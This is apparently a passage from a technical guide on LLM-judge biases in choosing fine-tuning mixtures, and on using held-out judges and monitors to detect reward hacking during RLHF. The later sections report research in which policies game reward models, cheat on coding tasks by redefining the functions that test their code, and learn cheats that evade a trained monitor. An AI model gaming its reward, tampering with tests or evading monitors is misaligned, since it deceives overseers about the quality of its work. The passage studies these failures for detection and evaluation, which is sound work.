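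The correction can also reverse a ranking. A Mistral-based model with very long responses had a higher win rate than Claude 3 Opus before the correction (34.9% versus 29.0%) but a lower one afterward (30.0% versus 40.4%).

### What length control misses

The regression doesn't distinguish useful length from padding. If a mixture trains the model to add a worked example where one helps, the responses will be longer and better, and the regression may attribute some of the improvement to length and remove it. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the developer wants to compare responses as if they had equal length.

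The regression also needs the difference in length between the two models' responses to vary. In the worked example above, the candidate's responses were always longer by the same amount, so in practice we could not have told from the verdicts how much of the 67% came from length. A high $\theta$ would explain the verdicts as well as a high $\phi$. Dubois and colleagues add a weak penalty on $\phi$, which makes the regression attribute the result to the model first, so some length bias would remain.

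Dubois and colleagues introduced the penalty to prevent people from cheating by cutting a model's bad responses down to a few characters, so that the regression attributed their poor results to length. When they did this to GPT-4's responses, the win rate was 3.7% without length control, 25.9% with length control but no penalty, and 12.2% with both. A developer choosing a mixture would have no reason to cheat in this way, but a mixture with cut-off examples could have the same effect by teaching the model to stop too early. The developer should therefore check the win rates with and without length control, and read some responses if the two rates rank the mixtures differently.

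### Choosing the longest training examples

Length bias is hardest to rule out when training mixtures differ in example length. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. They compared the resulting model with models trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples, on the 1,000 that GPT-3.5-Turbo scored highest, and on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that researchers had selected or written by hand.

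GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the longest examples to all three models it was compared with. Against the LIMA model, the longest-examples model won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 28.3%, for a win rate of 59% when ties count as half a win. GPT-3.5-Turbo had scored most of the longest examples only 3.5 out of 5, so a developer who selected examples by score would have discarded them.

Zhao and colleagues found several reasons to think that length bias was not the main cause of this result, even though the model's responses on AlpacaEval were about three times as long as those of the model trained on all of Alpaca. The LIMA model's responses were about as long in the direct comparisons, and it still lost. When the researchers raised the output limit for their best Llama 2 7B model, its responses became 38% longer, but its win rate fell only from 7.88% to 7.83%. They also made the other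 models write longer responses, and the judges still preferred the researchers' model. Finally, they asked human raters to ignore length and compare the model trained on the longest examples with the one trained on all of Alpaca. Across 425 preferences, the first model had a win rate of 71.0%.

The researchers consider this conclusive. It is good evidence that the longest examples taught the model something useful, but length may still have affected the size of the win rates. A model that has to continue past its natural stopping point may ramble and lose even to a response of the same length. Raters may also favor longer answers despite the instruction.

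Tests with known answers also ranked two of the datasets differently from the judge. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the longest examples to the LIMA model, but the LIMA model averaged 55.9% on a group of knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, compared with about 54% for the model GPT-4 preferred and 53.1% for the model before fine-tuning.

Zhao and colleagues suggest using the longest examples as a baseline for other ways of selecting data, which would also be a useful test of judge-based selection. If a complicated selection method does no better than choosing the longest examples, both may outperform the full dataset for the same reason.

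### Style over substance

Length is part of a broader problem, which is that a model can learn to sound like a better model without becoming more capable. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, by Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, described this problem in 2023 in models fine-tuned on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's responses. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, people and judges rated these models' responses almost as highly as ChatGPT's. But on standard benchmarks, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse.

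People made the same mistake as the judges, so a judge's agreement with people doesn't rule out this error. In 2024, Benjamin Feuer and colleagues combined many tests with known answers into SOS-Bench. They found that judges' preferences did not correlate with measured safety, knowledge or instruction following, and that judges gave style more weight than factual accuracy.

Style and substance can also improve together. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples to improve their style, structure and detail. The model trained on the rewritten examples had an AlpacaEval win rate of 6.00%, compared with 3.16% for the one trained on the originals. Its responses were slightly shorter, and it also had a higher benchmark average, 56.4%.

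Current judges differ greatly in how often they choose a polished style over a better response. Cao and colleagues tested them on pairs from RM-Bench in which the better response is plain and the worse one is longer and more elaborately formatted. Kimi-K3 chose the better response 83.6% of the time, Gemma 4 31B 81.5%, Gemma 3 27B 46.9% and Mistral Small 24B 29.7%. A developer who relied on Mistral Small to judge such pairs would usually reward the worse response.

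Using a stronger judge therefore works well here. Cao and colleagues' attribute weights seem to work even better, raising average accuracy on these pairs from 65.1% to 94.4%. But the plain response was almost always the right one in this set, so the weights could succeed just by penalizing length and formatting, which would give the wrong answer whenever the formatted response was better.

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general remedy for reward models, which also applies to judges that a developer trains. Correcting for length alone leaves other irrelevant features, including ones nobody has identified, so the method adds training pairs in which such features can't predict the preferred response. In some of these pairs, one response answers the prompt and the other was written for a different prompt, and the label favors the first whatever its style. In others, both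 responses were written for other prompts and the label is a tie. Accuracy on RewardBench, a test for reward models, rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. A policy trained with the improved reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 52.49% on AlpacaEval, compared with 33.46% for one trained with the original.

A developer can't retrain a judge that is available only through an online service, but can test whether it favors bullet points by showing it pairs of responses in which neither answers the prompt and only one uses bullet points. The judge should usually call a tie. If it regularly prefers the response with bullet points, it probably gives them some weight in ordinary comparisons too.

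### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own responses. Dubois and colleagues used three models as judges to compare a set of models against the same GPT-4-Turbo baseline. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4-Turbo gave it 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus gave it 28.2%.

Self-preference may account for only about 6 points of that difference. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate 12.8 points higher than GPT-4-Turbo gave it, but it also gave the three other models higher win rates than GPT-4-Turbo did, by about 7 points on average. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, and Mistral Large placed both GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus above itself.

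In the Gemma procedure, self-preference would matter mainly if the same model were both judge and baseline. Every candidate's win rate would then be too low, but the ranking might change little because all candidates would face the same disadvantage. The developer can avoid the problem by using different models for the two roles.

### Preference leakage

A judge may favor a model trained on text written by the judge or a related model, even if the judge wrote neither of the responses it is comparing. This bias, called preference leakage, can change a ranking when the candidates were trained on text from different models.

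In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B separately on each model's answers, producing six "student" models. The three models that wrote the answers then compared students built on the same pretrained model, using prompts from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, the preference leakage score for two models is

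$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

$$A_i = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}, \qquad A_j = \frac{W_{jj} + W_{ji}}{2}$$

$A_i$ is the average win rate that the two judges give to the student of model $i$. The score therefore measures how far each judge's rating of its own student exceeds the average of the two judges. If both students get 60% from their own teacher and 40% from the other, the averages are 50% and the score is 20%. These were the results:

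| Student | Models that wrote the data and judged | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
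| Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |

Every pair that includes Gemini has a high score, while the scores for the GPT-4o and Llama pair are close to zero. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama rate each other's style highly, so each favors the other's student about as much as its own. Most of the bias may also come from Gemini. The score can't distinguish between these explanations because it only measures disagreement between the two judges. A score near zero doesn't prove that either judge is fair, since they could share a bias.

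The researchers looked more closely at the pair with GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral students. When the training data came from other models trained on the judges' output, the average score was still 19% to 22%. It was 8.9% when the judges were different models from the same series as the models that wrote the data, such as GPT-4-Turbo for GPT-4o, and 2.8% when they were more distantly related, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

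Leakage also depended on the training method. When the researchers used DPO to train the students on choices GPT-4o and Gemini had made between existing responses, the leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for SFT on responses the two models had written. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on subjective tasks such as writing, where developers most need a judge.

Unlike self-preference, leakage does not seem to depend on the judge recognizing the writer. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' responses, accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, about chance. But a small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written a response was right 82.4% of the time. The students had evidently picked up recognizable habits from their teachers, and judges may respond to these habits without identifying their source.

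### How leakage can change the choice of a mixture

Developers often combine responses from several models into fine-tuning data, and candidate mixtures may differ in how much comes from each model. Suppose mixture A takes its mathematics explanations from GPT-4o and mixture B takes them from Gemini. If GPT-4o judges the models fine-tuned on each mixture, A may win because its explanations are better or because GPT-4o scores the resulting style higher.

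Li and colleagues replaced some of the 30,000 examples with human-written ones or with responses from other models. Leakage increased with the share of examples written by the judges, and there was no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

Even a small share of training data from the judge could affect which mixture is chosen. For two evenly matched students, a leakage score of 23.6% means that each wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other's does, a bias of 12 points from an even 50%. If leakage is proportional to the share, as the researchers describe it, a mixture with 10% of its data from the judge would gain about 1.2 points against one with 10% from the other model. That is more than the winner's true lead of 0.9 points over the average in the earlier example of choosing among 16 mixtures.

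Leakage matters less when all the candidates have the same proportion of data from each model. For example, Han and Huang used a newer GPT model to judge students trained on subsets of the same GPT-4-written dataset. The judge may have favored all the students, but it was unlikely to favor one over another because of leakage. The risk is greatest when a developer tests whether to add data from the judge itself. *WILDCHAT-50M* found that results depended strongly on which model wrote the responses, and a judge related to one of those models could exaggerate this effect.

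### Reducing leakage

The simplest precaution is to choose a judge unrelated to every model that wrote data for the mixtures. This can be difficult because developers often don't disclose what data they trained their models on. The low scores for GPT-4o and Llama also suggest that models from different companies can have similar preferences. A developer can check for leakage by repeating the comparison with a second judge from another family. If each judge gives the top rank to the mixture with data from models related to it, leakage is a likely explanation.

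Changing the responses before judging may also help. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite them to remove distinctive style while keeping the meaning. For the GPT and Gemini students, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. For the Llama and Gemini students, the score fell less, from 18.8% to 14.6% with style removed and to 14.5% with formatting removed. But rewriting also removes differences in style that users may care about.

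The researchers also tested remedies on pairs with human verdicts, where GPT-4 judged responses from students such as Vicuna. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred its own student than wrongly preferred the other model:

| Remedy | Excess errors in favor of the student (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Instructions to avoid the bias | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
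| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Neither instructions nor paraphrasing made a useful difference, although leakage scores were lower in the rewriting experiment. The most effective remedy was contextual calibration, which estimates the bias on a separate set of examples and adjusts the judge's scores. A developer can also use human labels to correct a win rate directly.

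Another option is a panel of judges from different families, but judges often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a nine-judge panel is worth about two independent votes. By the earlier formula for repeated ratings, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between the judges' errors. A panel can reduce leakage if only one member is related to the data, but if most members prefer longer responses, the majority vote will still favor them.

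## Checking an RLHF run against its reward model

A policy's reward can rise during RLHF without any improvement in its responses. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score a response receives as a sum:

$$\text{score} = q + B + \varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the true quality of the response, $B$ is the combined effect of the evaluator's biases, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Wang and colleagues define a policy as hacking its reward when the average of $B$ rises while the average of $q$ stays level or falls. The developer sees only the total, which rises whether the policy is improving or hacking its reward. They describe a judge that supplies the reward, but the same sum applies to a trained reward model.

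Retesting the reward model on its held-out preference pairs would not help, because those pairs don't include the new kinds of response the policy has learned to write.

A held-out judge can reveal reward hacking if its biases differ from the reward model's. If only the reward model overrates padding, a policy that learns to pad its responses will earn higher rewards without winning more of the judge's comparisons. The check fails for any exploit that the judge also overrates.

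### How quality rises and then falls

Tracking true quality through a run would require people to rate responses from many checkpoints. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and defined true quality as its score. The model came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early work on training models to follow instructions.

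The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then trained policies against the smaller models with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm) and scored the policies' responses with the gold model. In most runs they used no KL penalty.

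The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $R$ is the gain over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constant $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how strongly further optimization works against it. The slope of the curve is $a - b - b \ln d$, which is zero at

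$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$$

The gain there is $b\,d^*$, and it is back to zero at $e^{a/b}$, which is always $e$ times as far out as the peak. For example, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$:

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.68 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 6 | 36 | 1.70 |
| 9 | 81 | 1.09 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

Beyond 148 nats, the policy is worse than the SFT model it started from, although its reward may be the highest of the run.

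The curve is fairly flat near its peak. Stopping anywhere between 9 and 36 nats gives at least about 94% of the possible gain, so the developer doesn't have to find the exact peak. But the peak depends heavily on $b$, and is at 7 nats if $b$ is 0.5 and at 106 nats if $b$ is 0.3. A KL limit that suited the last reward model may therefore be far too loose or too strict for the next one, and a developer without a gold model has no direct way to measure $b$.

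Gao and colleagues think quality falls instead of leveling off mainly because the policy produces responses unlike any the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model that favors longer answers may keep rewarding length even when answers are absurdly long. Independent, normally distributed noise added to true quality can't explain the fall, because a policy with a higher reward would still have higher true quality on average. The gain in quality would just be smaller than the gain in reward, for the same reason that the winning data mixture's true lead is smaller than its apparent one.

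In a real run, it is normal for reward to grow faster than quality under any imperfect reward model, so the warning sign is a fall in quality.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, while $a$ hardly changed, so policies trained against them reached a higher peak, at a larger KL divergence. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size had little effect on where the peak came, with a 6-billion-parameter policy peaking at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

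At any given KL divergence, a policy trained with a KL penalty scored higher on the reward model used in training than one trained without the penalty, but no higher on the gold reward model. The penalty acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

They also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Here the gold score followed a slightly different formula, $d(a - bd)$. They chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a KL limit set for one method can't be used for the other.

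The gold model limits what these experiments can show. It is itself a reward model, so it may share weaknesses with the smaller ones, and its labels are perfectly consistent, unlike people's. The experiments also leave out cases where human raters prefer a response that only looks good.

### Later tests of the formula

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the formula to methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to human-written ones. The formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. This supports checking runs with a judge, because the rise and fall appeared in an ordinary win rate and not only in a gold model's score. Correcting for length in the training objective did not prevent the fall, and may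 have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed, they prove that the gain can never exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

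$K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of preference comparisons, $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit, because the preference data contain too little information to guide the policy.

Because the logarithm grows slowly, a developer who collects more preference data can loosen the KL limit only slightly. If $pM$ is 1,000, the useful KL divergence is about 7.6 nats and the gain is at most $3.9\sigma$. Ten times as much data raises these to 9.9 nats and $4.5\sigma$.

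Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain. But they used best-of-$n$ and a direct reweighting of the starting model's responses, not reinforcement learning. Since reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence for the same improvement, a developer shouldn't use limits such as 7.6 nats to set up an RLHF run.

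### Following a run with a judge

*Gemma* doesn't describe how the team compared the judge's verdicts with the reward. A developer could do it as follows:

1. Before training, have the SFT model respond twice to every held-out prompt. Use the first set of responses as the baseline and the second to confirm that the judge gives the SFT model about 50% against itself.
2. Save checkpoints at regular intervals. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so evenly spaced checkpoints are also roughly evenly spaced in $d$.
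3. Have each checkpoint respond to the held-out prompts, score the responses with the reward model, and estimate the KL divergence.
4. Have the judge compare the same responses with the baseline's, in random order, and compute the win rate.
5. Plot the reward, the win rate and the KL divergence together.

The reward model and the judge have to score the same responses. If the reward came from training prompts and the win rate from held-out ones, a policy that had merely overfitted to its training prompts would produce the same divergence as reward hacking.

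It also helps to put the reward and the win rate on one scale. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that scores 0.9 higher than another should win 71% of the time. Here is an invented run, with the third column's gains converted in this way as if every response had gained the same amount:

| Step | KL (nats) | Gain in reward | Win rate implied by the reward | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
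| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 5 | 0.9 | 71% | 58% |
| 400 | 20 | 1.7 | 85% | 63% |
| 600 | 45 | 2.4 | 92% | 61% |
| 800 | 80 | 3.0 | 95% | 52% |

At step 200 the two win rates differ by 13 points, but both are rising, so the reward model may only be overestimating a real improvement. By step 800 the reward model predicts that people would almost always prefer the policy to the SFT model, but the judge's win rate for the policy is close to 50%.

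Some of these changes could be noise. The next table gives each change in standard errors, for 1,000 prompts without ties. The last column uses the paired comparison and assumes that the two checkpoints get different verdicts on 300 prompts. The first and last rows compare one win rate with the 50% expected of the SFT model, so the paired comparison doesn't apply to them.

| Change in win rate | Standard errors, if independent | Standard errors, if paired |
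|---|---|---|
| 50% to 58% (start to step 200) | 5.1 | |
| 58% to 63% (step 200 to 400) | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 63% to 61% (step 400 to 600) | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 61% to 52% (step 600 to 800) | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| 50% to 52% (start to step 800) | 1.3 | |

The policy clearly improved up to step 400 and got worse after step 600. The two-point fall between those steps could easily be noise, and the developer would need about 5,900 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The last checkpoint cannot be distinguished from the SFT model.

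Stopping at the first decline would end many runs too early, because the later of two equally good checkpoints scores lower about half the time. It is safer to wait until the win rate is at least two standard errors below its best value, about 3.5 points in this example, and then confirm the fall on new prompts. The best value is partly luck, which makes a later decline look larger. If the policy beats the SFT model so often that the win rate no longer distinguishes one checkpoint from the next, the developer should switch to a stronger baseline.

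### What to do when the win rate falls

The simplest response is to stop the run and keep an earlier checkpoint, which in the example would be step 400. It is as good as step 600 by the judge's assessment, and closer to the SFT model, where the reward model is more reliable.

The developer could instead raise the KL penalty and train again. If Gao and colleagues' result holds for the run, this would use the compute of another run to produce roughly the policy already saved in the checkpoint. The result may not hold with other settings, so the developer can test it by comparing the two runs' win rates at the same KL divergence. The stronger penalty is worth using only if its win rate is higher in that comparison.

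Neither choice improves the reward model. To go further, the developer can collect new preferences on the policy's current responses, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues estimate what this would do if $a$ and $b$ stayed the same each time and the distances added up. With $k$ rounds of equal length, the gain becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d + b \ln k)$$

In the earlier example, splitting the distance of 4.5 into two rounds would raise the gain from 1.8 to 3.0. They expect the formula to fail for very short rounds and did not test it on repeated rounds of RLHF.

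### Other reasons for a fall

A win rate can fall without reward hacking, for example because the policy has forgotten how to do something. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, describes a version that improved overall but became worse at rhyming poems after being trained only on responses from the version just before it. The problem went away when the developers added the best responses from all earlier versions. With a separate win rate for each prompt set, this kind of loss would show up as a drop in one set and not the others.

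The judge and the human raters may also apply different standards. If the raters preferred cautious answers and the judge's rubric gives most weight to helpfulness, a policy that correctly learns caution will lose the judge's comparisons. The reward model is then working as intended, and the developer has to decide which standard to follow.

Faults in the evaluation can look like reward hacking. If a policy's responses keep getting longer, they will eventually reach the output limit, and the judge will mark down answers that stop mid-sentence. If the judge is accessed through an online service, an unannounced update could change the win rate between checkpoints. The developer can rule out such an update by having the judge repeat its comparisons for an old checkpoint.

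The most informative responses to read are those that the reward model scored much higher than the earlier checkpoint's but that turned a win into a loss. If most of them share a feature that doesn't help the user, such as the same closing paragraph, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model. If they have little in common, one of the other explanations is more likely. People can then compare a sample of these responses with the earlier checkpoint's to determine whether quality has fallen.

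### Two early checks

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether simulated raters could reproduce the rise and fall that occurs with human raters. They started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. They collected preferences from crowdworkers, from GPT-4 with a single prompt, and from a pool of 13 simulated annotators built from several language models and prompts, with a quarter of the pool's labels flipped at random.

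The researchers trained a reward model on each source's labels, optimized policies against it, and had the same source judge the policies against an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. They left out the simulated pool's random flips when it judged. With the crowdworkers and the pool, win rates rose along with the reward and then fell. Win rates never fell with the single GPT-4 prompt, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer.

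By the usual measure of a judge, agreement with the majority of human raters, one GPT-4 prompt scored 68%, slightly above another human's 66%. Dubois and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's labels were too consistent. They measured variability at 0.10 for GPT-4, 0.35 for people and 0.43 for the noisy pool. Noisier labels produce a worse reward model, which leaves the policy more errors to exploit. This explanation is plausible because every source judged policies trained on its own labels, so using the same source for training and judging can't account for the difference between sources.

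The overlap also led the simulated annotators to find a large improvement that people did not see. When the simulated annotators judged, the best PPO policy trained on the noisy pool's labels won 46.8% of comparisons and the SFT model won 36.7%. When people judged, the policy won 43% and the SFT model won 44%. A developer who gets preference labels from one model should therefore check the run with a judge from another model family, or with people.

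The Llama 2 developers worried about the same risk. They chose among versions of their chat model mainly by the scores of their latest reward models, which tracked human ratings well. Because those models also supplied the training signal, the developers added a more general reward model, trained on public preference datasets, to check for divergence from human preferences. They found none and suggested that regular updates might be preventing it. Gao and colleagues' estimate for repeated rounds is consistent with that explanation.

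A second reward model takes little compute, but it has also learned from preference pairs and may overrate the same features, such as length. Its agreement with the first is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from a different kind of evaluator. The Llama 2 developers also used GPT-4 as a judge, with the order of the responses shuffled. GPT-4 gave the latest version a win rate above 60% against ChatGPT, a smaller lead than their own reward model gave. In a separate human evaluation, the largest model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, a win rate of about 52% counting each tie as half a win. The human evaluation used different prompts, so the gap is only a rough estimate of how much GPT-4 overrated the model.

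### Asking directly about exploitation

A developer can also show the judge a single response and ask whether it exploits the evaluator. In the instructions, the developer might describe the task and the reward, list general signs of cheating, and ask for a score from 0 to 10. The developer then flags every response that scores above a threshold and tracks the flagged share across checkpoints.

Asking a judge directly whether each response exploits the reward model can be more sensitive than measuring a win rate. Suppose a tenth of the policy's responses are exploits, and each has a 20% chance of beating the baseline instead of 60%. The win rate falls by 4 points, or about 2.3 standard errors in a paired comparison on 1,000 prompts. If the other responses also improve, it may not fall at all. If the judge correctly flags 80% of the exploits and wrongly flags 5% of the other responses, the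 flagged share rises from 5% to 12.5%, or about 6 standard errors.

The advantage shrinks when exploits are rare. If only 2% of responses are exploits, the flagged share rises from 5% to 6.5%, which could be due to chance. Three quarters of the flagged responses are then false alarms, though the developer could still find the exploits by reading the 65 flagged responses.

But the judge can only flag an exploit it recognizes. Code that replaces its own tests looks suspicious even in a single response, while an answer that ends by inviting further questions looks suspicious only when nearly every answer ends that way. A win rate can reveal an exploit that nobody knows to look for, as long as the exploit makes the responses worse in the judge's view.

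### Finding when hacking began

To measure how accurately a detector dates the start of reward hacking, researchers need runs where they know when it started. Wang and colleagues created such runs by adding a known bias to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against a judge that scored responses by a rubric, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a particular word. They used the score without the bonus as the measure of true quality.

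The experiments covered four features on each of two datasets, one for instruction following and one for health advice. The policy learned to exploit the bonus for the feature in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the rewarded feature was probably so rare in the policy's responses that training seldom reinforced it.

Wang and colleagues placed the onset of hacking at the first step where the average gap between the scores with and without the bonus reached a threshold and the feature appeared in a minimum share of the top-scoring responses. They averaged both measures over five steps to reduce noise. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 and shares of 15% to 30%. They used the most common result as the reference onset and the earliest and latest as its range.

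Their detector is a language model agent that reads the training logs. It sees the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. It compares early responses with late ones, guesses which feature has spread, counts it with code, and narrows down the step at which it began to spread. They compared it with a simpler monitor that looks at three responses, with the policy's reasoning, from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. These are the results, in training steps:

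| Dataset and rewarded feature | Reference onset (range) | Agent's estimate | Simple monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, particular word | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Health, closing phrase | 91 (91–95) | 86 | none |
| Health, warm tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | none |
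| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | none |

The agent's estimates were 20 steps off on average. Most of that error came from the fixed format, which spread so gradually that the reference range covers 142 steps. The simple monitor missed all three health runs, and it still missed three of the six runs when given the scores. Reading the logs of one run cost about five cents with the better of the agent's two language models.

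The agent worked on complete logs after training had ended, so it did not give early warning. Some of its estimates fell before the reference onset only because it could look back from a point where the exploit was obvious. All six runs contained hacking, so the test did not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a clean run. Its explanations were less reliable than its dates. In the run that rewarded a closing phrase, it found the phrase but described the exploit as longer responses.

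Hacking began sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to occur in good responses. In the instruction runs, the particular word was slightly more common in successful responses early in training, and hacking began at step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful responses, and hacking began at step 478. At first, training makes a feature more common by reinforcing the good responses that contain it. A developer who suspects certain biases could use early responses to estimate which one the policy will exploit first.

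In one case from the same experiments, a win rate would have been misleading. After training on the instruction data with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 10.5 on the judge-scored benchmark Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without any bonus. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the model trained with the bonus scored lower, at 23.7 compared with 33.3. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge may have favored the behavior the hacked model had learned. Both models also lost most of their Arena-Hard comparisons, which leaves few prompts to separate them.

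Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) use a stricter definition of hacking in the main experiments of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Their policy, also Qwen3-4B, solves programming problems and can cheat by redefining the function that tests its code. They count a run as hacking once successful cheats outnumber correct solutions or the share of correct solutions falls below half its level before training. If the policy solves a third of the problems, more than a third of its responses must be cheats before the run counts. A developer following the responses should have noticed by then, so this definition is better for comparing remedies than for testing early detection.

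Without a monitor, every run on the hardest problems became a hacking run. On easier problems, only 60% of runs did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Honest solutions earned the same reward as cheating, and the policy found them more often on easier problems. A developer whose win rate keeps falling early in training could therefore also try easier prompts.

Wong and colleagues gave their judge a general description of reward hacking without mentioning the loophole, and set its threshold so that it flagged about 5% of honest responses. They used its verdicts to penalize the policy during training, so it was not a held-out judge. The judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted its accuracy during training, because the policy learned to write cheats that the judge did not flag. A developer who tests a detector only on old examples of hacking may overestimate how well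 it will work on the next run.

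## When the policy's exploits also fool the judge

A held-out judge will miss reward hacking if it shares enough of the reward model's bias. Suppose that during part of a run the true quality of the policy's responses changes by $\Delta q$, while the reward model's bias in their favor grows by $\Delta B$. If the judge shares a fraction $s$ of that bias, its score for the policy changes by

$$\Delta q + s\,\Delta B$$

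Suppose a policy's quality falls by 0.5 while the reward model's bias in its favor grows by 2. A judge that shares a tenth of that bias will score the policy 0.3 lower, and the developer will notice the decline, but a judge that shares half of it will score the policy 0.5 higher, and the developer will keep the worse checkpoint.

A judge can overrate a policy for two reasons. It may share errors with the reward model, so that a policy trained only on the reward model learns to fool the judge too. Or the developer may train the policy on the judge's verdicts or use them to choose among many policies, which favors policies that exploit the judge's own errors. Keeping the judge out of training prevents most of this second problem but does not correct the errors the judge shares with the reward model.

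### How much pressure selection adds

Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest win rate. The judge has a weakness that the reward model lacks, such as overrating answers that end with a quotation, and a checkpoint picked at random has a probability $p$ of exploiting it. The checkpoint the developer keeps can exploit the weakness only if at least one of the 20 does, so

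$$P(\text{the chosen checkpoint exploits it}) \le 20p$$

If $p$ is 0.1%, selection can raise the risk to at most 2%. Selection can't make any other property of the chosen policy more than 20 times as likely either, so the KL divergence between the chosen policy and a random pick is at most $\ln 20$, or about 3 nats.

Reinforcement learning moves a policy much further than selection does. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies directly on judges' verdicts. In two setups that Wang compared, the policy had moved between 5 and 16 nats per response by the time the judge was accepting about 30% of the wrong answers it would once have rejected. The 3 nats from selection, by comparison, are the total for the policy's responses to all prompts.

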